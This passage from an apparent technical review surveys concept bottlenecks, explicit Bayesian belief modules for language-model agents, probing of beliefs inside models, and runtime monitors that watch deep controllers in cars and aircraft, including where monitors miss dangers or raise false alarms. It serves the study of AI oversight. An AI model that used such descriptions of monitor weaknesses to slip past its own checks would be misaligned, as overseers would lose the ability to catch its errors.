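The concepts for objects and scenes carry little information about the answer, and the earlier accuracy came from leakage, so the penalty is not really to blame for the collapse. With the weak penalty on scenes, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, yet the model still scored 100% on a task where the concepts alone support about 30%. Information about the answer must still have been getting through, so the measure may understate leakage. On the mixed photographs, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage.

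The penalty made corrections more reliable. Without it, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results as long as some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where little had leaked even without the penalty, the methods performed almost equally well.

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the connections instead. The designer specifies which concepts may influence which classes, so that "T-shirt" depends only on "tops". They define leakage as accuracy above the 60% that the true concepts allow. On the clothing pictures, their restriction reduced accuracy to 57%, which eliminated leakage by that definition, though a model could score 57% and still be using some hidden information. Restricting only the links between concepts left accuracy at 90%, or 68% when the model also had to treat certain concepts as mutually exclusive.

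To regain the lost accuracy, they also add a side channel that carries unnamed information straight to the answer, which raised accuracy to 92%. During training they switch the channel off at random, so that the model learns to use the concepts where it can. People still can't read the information in the channel, but they know where it is, can measure its influence and can switch it off. Corrections helped less in models that relied more on the channel.

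The causal model of De Felice and colleagues scored 92% on the same clothing task, again far above what the concepts alone allow, so a correct causal graph between concepts does not prevent a model from using other information.

### From classifying to controlling

Almost all of this evidence comes from classification, but leakage can occur in a controller for the same reason. If training rewards good braking and the named concepts leave out useful information, training also favours an encoder that hides that information in the concept values. A concept can also be accurate but have little bearing on the action.

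In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two simulated control tasks, one in which an aircraft follows another through its manoeuvres and one in which a car drives around a track. They added a concept layer to trained deep policies so that every action has to pass through it. To measure each concept's influence, they swapped its internal values between similar situations and recorded how much the action changed.

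In an earlier design of this kind, the aircraft's concepts were 91% and 98% accurate for its two pairs of manoeuvres, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect on the action. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so 50% is the share expected if influence were spread at random. The car's figure was 33%, which also matches chance because one concept in three is present. A person who saw the "climb" concept activate would have learned that the aircraft was climbing, but could not have inferred that this concept was driving the controls.

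Rountree and colleagues changed the layer so that an absent concept contributes nothing to the action. They also added training penalties, including one that applies if changing an absent concept's value changes the action. The share carried by present concepts rose to 94.5% on the aircraft and 89.8% on the car. Most of the gain came from the new layer, since the shares were already 88.1% and 87.5% without the penalties. The aircraft followed its expert's actions about as closely as with the earlier design. The car's error was 28 times as high, although Rountree and colleagues judged by eye that it could still complete the track.

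The concepts in these tests are names of manoeuvres, such as "left", "right", "climb" and "dive", so they show what the controller is about to do more than why. The result also depends on correct labels. In separate runs on the aircraft, making 10% of the concept labels wrong cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the concepts barely changed.

The correction experiments are harder to transfer to control. In all of them, a program supplied the corrections from stored labels, so the corrections were always right and took no time. A person supervising a car has a fraction of a second to respond and may be mistaken. A correction to a photograph also only has to work once. If a driver corrects the car by telling it that a shape is a pedestrian, the encoder will probably misclassify the shape again in the next image, a tenth of a second later. A dynamic Bayesian network could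 carry the correction forward, but none of these experiments included one.

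## Explicit Bayesian beliefs for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and adds the result to a text log. The log contains what the agent has observed, but no probabilities for the things it cannot observe. Engineers can add a module outside the model that keeps a belief, which assigns probabilities to named possibilities, and updates it by Bayes' rule, as a dynamic Bayesian network does. The language model then generates words or actions based on that belief. A person can read the belief at any step, and could overwrite it without changing the model's weights.

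### Listening for a tiger

In the Tiger problem, a standard test of decisions under uncertainty, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

The module updates its belief in the same two steps as the dynamic network in the fog example:

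1. *Predict.* It works out how the last action, a, may have changed the hidden state. The new probability of state s′ is Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), where b(s) is the old probability of state s and T is the chance of moving from s to s′.
2. *Correct.* It multiplies each result by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, unlike in the fog example, where obstacles could appear or disappear between readings. The belief starts at 50% for each side. After a sound from the left, the products are 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the right, so the chance that the tiger is on the left is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075), or 85%. A second sound from the left gives products of 0.7225 and 0.0225, which raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 97%.

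| Sounds so far | Chance the tiger is on the left | Average points from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| Left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Left, right | 50% | −45 |
| Left, left | 97% | +6.7 |

After one sound, losing 1 point to listen again is better than opening a door. After two sounds that agree, opening a door is better.

### Showing the model only the belief

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) connected a module of this kind to a language model. At every step, the engine writes a fresh prompt containing the current belief and a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards. The model never receives the log of past actions and observations.

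The log is hidden from the language model because different histories can support the same belief. "Left, right, left" and a single "left" both give 85%, so the best action is the same, but a model that reads the two logs may act differently. If it sees only the belief, its prompt is identical in both cases, and any difference in its actions comes from random sampling. Hiding the log also makes the agent easier to predict, because an engineer could run the model at 50%, 85% and 97% beforehand and learn how it will behave in nearly every episode.

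Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that such an agent's choices depend on its history only through the belief, and that its expected reward matches what the same policy would earn if the belief were a fully visible state. The proof assumes that the engine has the right probabilities for how states change and produce observations, and that the model keeps no memory between calls. They also say in the abstract that the agent inherits the optimality guarantees of classical planning theory. But the proof would hold even for a model that always opened the left-hand door, so it doesn't show that the language model chooses well, as they acknowledge later in the paper.

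The abstract also lists six baselines, ten ablations (tests with one part removed or changed) and a repeat on an open-weights model. The budget allowed only two baselines and three ablations, all with GPT-4o, and no repeat. One baseline saw only the latest observation. The other kept a belief in its own words. In 40 Tiger episodes, both baselines always opened a door on the first turn, relying on a single sound, and chose correctly in 32. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38. This is close to the result of following the table above exactly, which would mean listening about 1.7 more times and choosing correctly 97% of the time.

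The average discounted reward was 3.1 with the engine and −12.0 for each baseline, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−4.4 to 8.2 with the engine and −25.8 to 1.8 for the baselines). The paper wrongly describes the engine's interval as excluding zero. The comparison is also a weak test of beliefs kept in words, because the agent that kept its beliefs this way acted before it had a second sound to take into account.

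The ablations used 25 episodes each. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at 50%, and 23 episodes ran out of time with the agent still listening. Without the prediction step, the agent chose correctly 23 times, compared with 21 for the complete engine, which is unsurprising because the tiger does not move. An earlier published version of the engine mistakenly omitted the prediction step, an error this test could not have revealed. More random sampling from the language model did not change the number of correct choices. On a second task, a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 possible states, the three agents' rewards were too close to separate statistically.

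The engine flags any observation that is impossible under its world model, which helps an operator notice some errors. This check would usually miss a probability that is wrong but plausible, like the detection rate in the fog example. If listening were right only 60% of the time, two agreeing sounds should give a belief of 69%, but an engine with 85% in its table would still report 97%. The agent would then open a door and lose 24 points on average. Chattopadhayay and Halder did not test whether operators find or fix such errors.

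### Letting the model ask

Hiding the log is impractical when a task involves much more than one hidden fact. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, instead let the model keep its log and query a separate module for its belief about facts such as where an object might be. They tested three language models on three text games, including one in which the agent does household chores. Every agent performed better with both access to the belief and a check on whether each action was valid, though the strongest model had little room for improvement in two of the games.

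Part of the gain came from representing uncertainty, not just from keeping better records. A module that stored only what the agent had already seen helped less than one that also listed where unseen objects could be. When some places were more likely than others, agents given the probabilities found objects sooner than agents given only the list, although both did about equally well by the end.

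However, Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs by hand from the games' own rules. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief, the agent ran out of moves searching shelves, drawers and other places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it received a list of permitted places, which no real kitchen has, and eventually looked in the can.

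### One number for stubbornness

A person can read the Tiger agent's belief, but a test of controllability should also change a setting and check that behaviour changes accordingly. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated townspeople, called Bayesian Chronicle Agents, who discuss whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Each agent's opinion is a probability stored outside the language model. When an agent speaks, the model turns the probability into a short remark. A second call to the model scores the remark's support for the railway from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule then updates the listeners' opinions.

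The number κ sets how stubborn an agent is. The agent starts as if it had already received κ remarks, divided between the two sides to match its initial opinion, and every new remark counts as one more. An agent at 50% with κ = 1 starts with half a remark on each side. One fully supportive remark moves it to 1.5 / 2, or 75%. With κ = 16, the same remark moves it to 9 / 17, or 53%.

The rule also reduces the weight of past remarks by 30% at each step, while the starting opinion keeps its full weight. Over a long discussion, an agent with κ = 16 ends up giving 83% of the weight to its starting opinion and 17% to what others say. With κ = 1, the starting opinion gets 23%. If past remarks kept their full weight, they would eventually outweigh any starting opinion, and every group would end in agreement.

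Akbar and colleagues set κ to seven values between 0.5 and 32 and ran discussions with four language models. They then estimated each setting from how far listeners' opinions moved after hearing a speaker whose opinion was known. The estimates were in the right order for all four models but were generally too low, with 32 estimated at 25 to 30 and 1 at 0.3 to 0.5.

This is good evidence that the setting is preserved through translation into words and back, but weaker evidence of control over a language model, because the module applies κ exactly. The calculation also uses the opinions in the module's log, so no one could have repeated it from the remarks alone. However, Akbar and colleagues checked whether the stored opinions matched what the agents expressed by asking each agent to rate its own view from 0 to 100. The ratings followed the stored opinions almost perfectly.

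### How a balanced group drifted to 1%

The results were much worse when every agent was easy to persuade. Akbar and colleagues started groups of 20 agents with opinions averaging 50% and set κ to 0.1. Each group reached agreement, as the theory predicts, but it should have settled near 50%.

| Language model | Final support for the railway |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
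| Llama 4 Scout | 1% |

The errors arose when the agents communicated in language. With Claude, an opinion of 35% reached the listeners as 24%, while opinions in favour of the railway reached them roughly unchanged. With Llama, every opinion reached them as less favourable to the railway than it was. The GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, so their errors largely cancelled in a balanced group.

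A small one-sided error grows because each agent repeats what it has absorbed. An agent that has almost no starting opinion and receives 19 slightly distorted remarks in a round ends up near the distorted value. Its next remark starts from that value, and the language distorts it again. Stubborn agents resisted the drift because their starting opinions kept pulling them back. In groups that mixed κ = 16 with κ = 1, the final opinions matched the theory closely on all four models. Raising κ would therefore reduce the drift, but would also make agents respond less to accurate remarks.

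The beliefs were readable throughout, and every update was arithmetically correct. The module still could not prevent the drift, because it received only a score for each remark and treated the error in that score as evidence. An overconfident obstacle detector misleads a Bayesian network in the same way. Anyone who saw only the final figure of 1% would have seen a confident consensus and no sign of a fault.

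The fault is detectable from the log, which stores both the speaker's opinion and the score that the listeners received. The average gap between the two over many remarks shows the direction of each model's bias, but not whether the error arose in writing the remarks or in reading them. Akbar and colleagues had already adjusted the scores for overconfidence, using 100 remarks that a person had labelled. That adjustment treats both sides of 50% alike, so it could not remove a bias towards one side. They leave a directional correction to future work.

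### The same setting on different models

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with two settings. *Uptake* determines how much new arguments count, and *anchoring* determines how much the agent's initial arguments count. The engine extracts each argument from a message, scores its strength from 0 to 1, and adds ln(1 + strength × setting) to the total for its side. The difference between the totals is converted to a stance between −1 (against) and +1 (for), and the language model writes a reply to fit that stance. If a stance shifts unexpectedly, a person can look up which arguments changed it and by how much.

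Yang and colleagues had agents argue for compulsory voting against a fixed series of counterarguments. All the agents started at about +0.93. With GPT-4o mini, the final stance was +0.81 at an uptake of 0.2 and −0.49 at an uptake of 1. Two other models moved in the same direction but ended at −0.96 and −0.99 at the highest setting. A person could predict that higher uptake would move an agent further, but not where a given setting would leave an agent on an untested model.

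Yang and colleagues also compared the engine with agents that were only instructed to reconsider their stance after each message. Pairs of agents started 1.5 apart and finished 0.53 apart with the engine and 1.12 apart with the instruction alone. They note that such results largely reflect the rule they chose, since the engine calculates the stance and imposes it on the model.

Real people's opinions are harder to fit. Yang and colleagues replayed the arguments that 2,495 people had received in online discussions and tried to reproduce their final opinions. The typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 when assuming that nobody changed their mind. For the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments, the errors were 0.395 and 0.718 respectively, but that group can be identified only once the final opinions are known.

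### Beliefs that the model writes itself

In a simpler design, the language model writes down its belief and the reasons for it, then revises the text at each step, without a separate module. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that keeps a probability, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions while it searches the web. Murphy scored forecasts on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Across 400 questions, keeping the written belief raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

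Murphy also tried replacing the model's own revisions with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. The program updated the odds by the ratio of the two ratings. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, while the model's own revisions scored 70.4 on the same evidence. Ignoring the search results scored 63.1. Murphy had tuned the weight of the evidence on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the explicit method. The model's ratings were evidently poor estimates of the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs.

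The written belief is harder to audit, though. In one run, the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its probability stayed at 65% for seven steps, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its answer, without any new search result. The model had drawn on earlier signs that the site used fixed map images, and the lower figure was the better forecast, since the name did not appear. But nobody could have predicted the drop from the written belief, and there was no rule for checking its size.

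### Beliefs inside the model

Another option is to look for beliefs that the language model already has, most simply by asking it to state probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether one hidden number per question can account for a model's answers to many prompts, and finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of that number, especially in highly capable models. However, asking a model for a probability does not provide a way to change it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a language model mixes beliefs, intentions and instructions in the same internal values, so engineers cannot adjust them separately.

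Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, tested how far a belief inside a model can be read and changed. Their models have to infer a user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time from earlier choices, then recommend one of three flights. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program agreed with that program 84% of the time, while a version trained on the flights users actually chose agreed with it 69% of the time.

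Tsvilodub and colleagues read the beliefs by fitting simple linear formulas, called probes, to the values in each of the network's layers. The probes could recover a belief about the user's preferences from about the fifteenth layer onwards in both versions. The researchers then tried to change a belief by blending in values typical of a different preference. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

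Editing one layer at one position in the text had no effect. With eight middle layers edited at 33 positions, the Bayesian-trained model scored 77%. Probes could still read the belief in the upper layers, but editing it there had no useful effect. The other version also contained a readable belief, but it scored only 52% even with its middle layers edited.

A person who relied on such a probe could therefore read a belief accurately, correct it, and see no change in the model's behaviour. With an external module, changing the belief at least changes the model's input. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried using an explicit formula to choose the flight from the decoded belief. Agreement with the ideal program rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the other. The belief a person reads then also determines the choice, but the network still produces that belief.

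### The case for Bayesian orchestration

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using explicit beliefs for the larger job of coordinating several language models and tools. They consider making the language models themselves Bayesian too computationally demanding and conceptually unclear. A model's next-word probabilities are also a poor guide to action, because the model may be uncertain about the wording of an answer but not its content, or the reverse. They would leave the models as they are and add a controller that keeps a belief about the task. The controller would request more evidence only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

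The main example is a group of agents writing a piece of software. The controller tracks the chance that the code will pass its tests and treats each agent's message as evidence, with its likelihood raised to a power α that reflects the agent's reliability. Suppose the belief is 60%, and a checking agent issues a warning that is three times as common for failing code as for passing code. With α = 1, the belief falls to 33%. With α = 0.5, for a less reliable agent, it falls to 46%. The controller could then run another check, stop, or pass the decision to a person.

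Papamarkou and colleagues propose this design but report no experiments. They concede that ordinary prompting works well in short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that its lack of explicit probabilities limits it. But they argue that fixed workflows will become harder to design as tasks get longer, the number of tools grows and mistakes become more serious. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can also make decisions under uncertainty without storing a belief. Papamarkou and colleagues think an explicit belief is better when a system must decide whether information is worth gathering or when to call in a person.

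A harder objection is that someone has to estimate how likely a given free-text message would be if the code were good or bad. This may only move the difficulty from the language model to the controller. Proponents answer that engineers can learn these likelihoods from past tasks with known outcomes, keep recalibrating them, and give doubtful evidence less weight. Murphy's explicit updates used ratings from a language model instead of likelihoods learned from outcomes, so their poor score does not refute this proposal, but it does show how much depends on where the likelihoods come from.

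Agents that share a model or a source can also repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose three agents each report that the code is good, and each report is three times as likely if the code is good as if it is bad. A controller that starts with a 50% belief that the code is good and treats the reports as independent will reach 96%. If the second and third agents only repeat the first, the belief should be 75%. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend combining such reports cautiously, but list how to do this well as an open research problem.

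They also consider whether a belief might make a system less interpretable by replacing an agent's written reasoning with a few probabilities. They reply that the system can keep the reasoning and show it next to the probabilities and costs behind each decision. But elsewhere in the paper, they want to hide the belief updates from users and show them only simple controls, such as a confidence threshold. Developers could still inspect the beliefs in logs, but a user who moved the threshold would be changing how the system acts on a belief they could not see.

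## Monitors that watch a deep controller while it runs

A system can also use an explicit belief to monitor a deep controller without guiding it. The monitor has readable parts and receives the same sensor data as the deep network, along with the network's outputs. At every step, it calculates either a risk, which is the probability of a named danger, or a surprise, which is the gap between what it predicted and what the sensors then measured. When that number passes a threshold, the system warns a person, slows down or stops.

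### Choosing a threshold

Any threshold for stopping is a compromise between missed dangers and needless stops. Suppose a well-calibrated monitor rates 1,000 moments of driving. It gives 800 of them a 1% risk, 120 a 10% risk, 50 a 40% risk and 30 an 80% risk, so about 64 are dangerous.

| Stop when the risk is at least | Dangerous moments missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 144 |
| 30% | 20 | 36 |
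| 60% | 40 | 6 |

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the 5% threshold is by far the best of these. If it is only three times as bad, 30% is better. A more accurate monitor would improve the figures in every row, but someone would still have to choose a threshold.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A camera on the wing sends images to a deep network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network estimates the nose wheel's distance from the centre line and the error in the aircraft's heading. A conventional controller steers by these estimates, so a wrong estimate can take the aircraft off course.

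The monitor is a dynamic Bayesian network whose hidden variable is the true distance from the centre line, divided into nine bands. The observed variables are the deep network's two estimates, the camera image, and a yes-or-no flag for images unlike the training data. Arrows run from the previous true distance and the previous estimates to the current true distance, because the estimates determine the steering. Arrows also run from the image and the flag to the true distance, so that an unfamiliar image counts for less.

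Asaadi and colleagues used simulated taxi runs to estimate the probabilities of moving from one band to another. They gave every band an equal probability before adding the data, so the monitor assigns the bands equal probability in a situation that the simulations never covered. They trained 280 decision trees to relate images to distances. A person can read the graph and the tables but would struggle to read that many trees.

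The aircraft is supposed to stay within two metres of the centre line. The monitor calculates the probability that it is doing so by adding the probabilities of the seven middle bands, which came to about 95% in the published example. It can also forecast about two seconds ahead. Asaadi and colleagues based that period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit.

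The system treats the requirement as broken when the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30%. Its developers chose this figure with their industrial partners to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often. By the same arithmetic as in the fog example, a 30% threshold implies that crossing the limit is about three times as bad as a stop. That threshold may be reasonable for a two-metre drift, which the aircraft can correct, but it would be far too lax for the edge of the runway. The system combines the probability with a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway, then issues "stop", "slow down" or "continue".

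Asaadi and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator with two versions of the deep network, A and B, trained in different light and weather. The test conditions were new to both the networks and the monitor. For comparison, the table also shows results from using the network's own distance estimate as the alarm.

| Network and conditions | Excursions caught, network alone | Excursions caught, monitor | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, monitor |
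|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| A, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| A, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| B, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| B, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

Under the overcast midday sky, network B wrongly estimated that the aircraft was inside the limit in 99% of the moments when it was outside. The monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but it also raised an alarm in a fifth of the safe moments. If the aircraft were outside the limit 1% of the time, about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

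These results do not show how much the Bayesian network contributed. The decision trees estimate the aircraft's position from the same images as the deep network, so some or all of the gain may come from having a second estimate. Testing the trees alone would have settled this. Asaadi and colleagues also designed a display of the probability for the safety crew and revised it after feedback from their partners, but they did not measure whether it helped the crew to intervene.

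### Risk from a hazard diagram

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, built their monitor from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers already use. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle, and the consequences on the right. Between them are barriers, measures that may stop one event from leading to the next. The diagram is a directed graph without cycles, and each barrier's chance of success depends on the current conditions, so it closely resembles a Bayesian network restricted to simple chains of events.

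The main test used a simulated car that a deep network guides through a city. There are two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The deep network itself is the barrier against both, because it should slow the car down. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and only a radar-based emergency brake can prevent a collision. The monitor calculates

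collisions per minute = threats per minute × chance that the network fails × chance that the brake fails,

working out the first two factors for each threat and adding the results before multiplying by the third.

Suppose the car meets two obstacles a minute, the network fails on 10% of them, and the brake fails in 20% of those cases. The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions per minute. If dirt on a camera raises the network's failure rate to 40%, the expected rate rises to 0.16. A person can see from the calculation that the camera, not the radar, caused the increase.

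The network's chance of success depends on seven measurements. Six are yes-or-no outputs from detectors that check the car's three cameras for blur and blockage. The seventh comes from another deep network, which measures how much the scene differs from those in its training data. The brake's chance of success depends on rain and on whether the radar works.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated these probabilities from simulations in which only one threat could occur, 300 of them for vehicles in the car's path. If a barrier fails in k of n simulations under some condition, they estimate its failure rate as (k + 1) / (n + 2). Nine failures in 48 simulations with a blurred camera would give 20%. No failures in eight simulations would still give 10%, so a short run of successes does not bring the estimated failure rate to zero.

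They estimated the effect of each measurement separately and then combined the results. This needs much less data than testing all 64 combinations of the six yes-or-no outputs, but it assumes the measurements are independent of one another given whether the barrier worked. Low sun could break this assumption by affecting all three cameras at once.

The validation used 608 simulated runs in varied weather, some with camera faults. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute, which corresponds to a 56% chance of at least one collision in a minute. Runs with higher estimated risk had more collisions on average, although the monitor tended to overestimate the risk when its estimate exceeded one collision per minute.

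Hartsell and colleagues also compared the changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829. The changing estimate had the better log likelihood, −709.8 against −740.7. Over 608 runs, that means it gave the observed outcome of a typical run about 5% more probability. The constant rate had an advantage in this comparison, because they had calculated it from the same results. The monitor therefore carries useful information about risk, but the gain on each run was small.

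This car crashes often enough to provide plenty of failures to learn from, but a finished product would not. Hartsell and colleagues point out that a finished product's accidents would come from rare combinations of conditions, which random simulations seldom include. They suggest directing the simulations towards those combinations. The braking network described earlier also had too few of these rare cases in its training.

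The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the detectors that supply its inputs raise the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that added time.

Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the control software redistributed the work among the thrusters. They suggest that the car could stop, or the underwater vehicle could surface, when the estimate is high. They tested how accurate the estimates were, but not how many collisions stopping or surfacing would prevent.

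### A monitor for automated parking

The taxiing and bow-tie monitors came from a US defence research programme called Assured Autonomy. Later monitors keep the same arrangement but produce their alarms in other ways. The 2025 braking monitor described at the start uses simulation and a formula instead of a table of past failures. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), from the German institute fortiss, extends the Bayesian approach to include the quality of the deep network's training and testing. It applies this method to a self-parking car in which a deep network detects objects and an emergency brake acts when one is too close.

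The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and works backwards to its causes. This produces a fault tree, which shows whether a failure needs all of its causes or just one. Each event in the tree then becomes a node in a Bayesian network, and each junction becomes a conditional probability table. If two independent causes have probabilities of 10% and 20%, a failure that needs both has a probability of 2%, and a failure that needs only one has a probability of 28%.

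The variables include rain, fog, snow, lighting, the sun's angle, the road surface and the car's speed. Most have stated bands, such as "heavy rain" for at least 0.77 centimetres an hour. Other nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the detector is. The program estimates this uncertainty by running the detector several times with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. Experts fill in most of the probability tables at first, and simulation data can refine them. While the car drives, the network combines the current conditions with the other nodes into a confidence score.

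Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulations to learn rules for where the system can operate safely, but two of the published rules contradict each other. Under certain lighting, visibility and sun conditions, one rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the safe range, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. By these rules, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day is both inside and outside the safe range. The paper does not mention the conflict, but an engineer could find it by reading the rules.

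Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the program in a driving simulator, where it recalculated the confidence score as the weather changed. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, so there is no evidence yet that a low score warns of a missed pedestrian. Their main contribution is a systematic way to turn ordinary safety documents into a monitor.

### Learning what is normal

All of these monitors need someone to list the dangers in advance. Researchers at the University of Genoa and Carlos III University of Madrid instead model normal driving and treat any departure from it as abnormal. Their design combines a self-organising map, a dynamic Bayesian network and deep networks. *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version, and *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous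 Vehicles* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. "Self-awareness" here means only that the system can predict its own states and detect when the predictions fail.

For the 2020 version, a person drove a small vehicle around a building on a rectangular route. The system recorded its position every 0.11 seconds and a video frame every 0.05 seconds. The position model works as follows:

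1. A simple filter predicts that the vehicle will stay where it is. The errors in this prediction give the vehicle's actual velocity.
2. A self-organising map groups the positions and velocities, with more weight on velocity. It produced 115 situations, each consisting of a place and a typical velocity.
3. The program calculates how often each situation follows each of the others, depending on how long the vehicle has already spent in the current one. These figures become the transition probabilities of a dynamic Bayesian network.
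4. During a new drive, a *particle filter* keeps up to 50 guesses about the current situation. Each guess predicts the next position by adding the typical velocity, multiplied by the time step, to the current position. Guesses that fit the measurements gain weight and the others die out.
5. The median error of these predictions is the alarm signal. If the vehicle is too far from every known situation, the program assigns it to an extra "dummy" situation.

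A different model handles the video, using *generative adversarial networks*, in which one deep network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. One pair predicts from a single frame how each part of the picture is moving, and another pair predicts the frame from the movement. These networks were first trained only on straight driving, so they failed on bends. A self-organising map then grouped the frames by appearance, movement and prediction error, and the groups with large errors became training data for further networks.

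The video model has seven situations, some for straight driving and some for bends. These recur on every side of the building, so a person could give them general names. The position model's 115 situations are tied to particular places, so they are more precise, but a person has far more of them to inspect.

### An emergency stop, step by step

In one test, a pedestrian crosses the vehicle's path and the driver stops. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second. While the road is clear, the position model predicts that the vehicle will advance 22 centimetres in each step, and the error is close to zero.

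When the pedestrian comes into view, the position signal does not change, because its model has no information about pedestrians. The video signal rises gradually as the view of the pedestrian improves. When the driver brakes, the position model still predicts a movement of 22 centimetres, but the vehicle stays still, so the error jumps. The vehicle also remains in the same situation for longer than the transition probabilities imply.

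The video signal peaks while the vehicle is stationary and the pedestrian is in full view. It falls sharply once the pedestrian has passed and the vehicle moves on. The position signal returns to normal more gradually.

The position signal therefore rises only after the driver has reacted, so it records an evasive manoeuvre too late to warn the driver that one is needed. The video signal can rise sooner but may still be late. In another test, the driver made a U-turn to avoid a standing pedestrian. The video signal hardly changed when the pedestrian first appeared, because the program averages the error over the whole picture and the pedestrian filled only a small part of it. The signal rose once the pedestrian was in full view and the vehicle had begun to turn.

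Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured detection by the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment has a higher alarm signal than a randomly chosen normal one (50% for random guessing).

| Guesses in the particle filter | U-turn | Emergency stop | Time for position model | Time for video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 85.1% | 8 ms | 190 ms |
| 25 | 94.1% | 93.0% | 33 ms | 190 ms |
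| 50 | 96.2% | 96.1% | 65 ms | 190 ms |

These scores are high, but they come from two manoeuvres on the route that the models had learned. They also don't depend on any particular threshold, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a driver would get in a day. The position model keeps up with its measurements, but the video model is too slow for frames that arrive every 50 milliseconds.

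In this design, "abnormal" means "not seen before", so a harmless detour would raise an alarm and a dangerous habit of the original driver would count as normal.

Thekke Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues (2020), in *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles*, replaced the self-organising map with growing neural gas, so nobody has to fix the number of situations beforehand. They also trained separate models for position and for three pairs of signals: steering with power, velocity with power, and steering with velocity. Each model has its own alarm, so a person can see whether the vehicle's position or its response to the controls is unexpected.

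### Finding the vehicle from video alone

Slavic, Zontone and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle localization in an explainable dynamic Bayesian network framework for self-aware agents*, use this kind of model to find a vehicle's position from its camera. Position data are available only during training. A deep network compresses each image into 16 to 128 numbers, and growing neural gas clusters these numbers jointly with the vehicle's position and velocity. During a test, a particle filter estimates the likely situation from the sequence of images. Each situation has its own linear formula for estimating the position.

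They tested the method on a shopping cart in a shop, a vehicle in a courtyard and a drone on two indoor routes. The table compares its average error, in metres, with that of two methods that find the most similar training image and return its position. One uses image features learned only from the same training data, and the other uses a network already trained on more than a million photographs.

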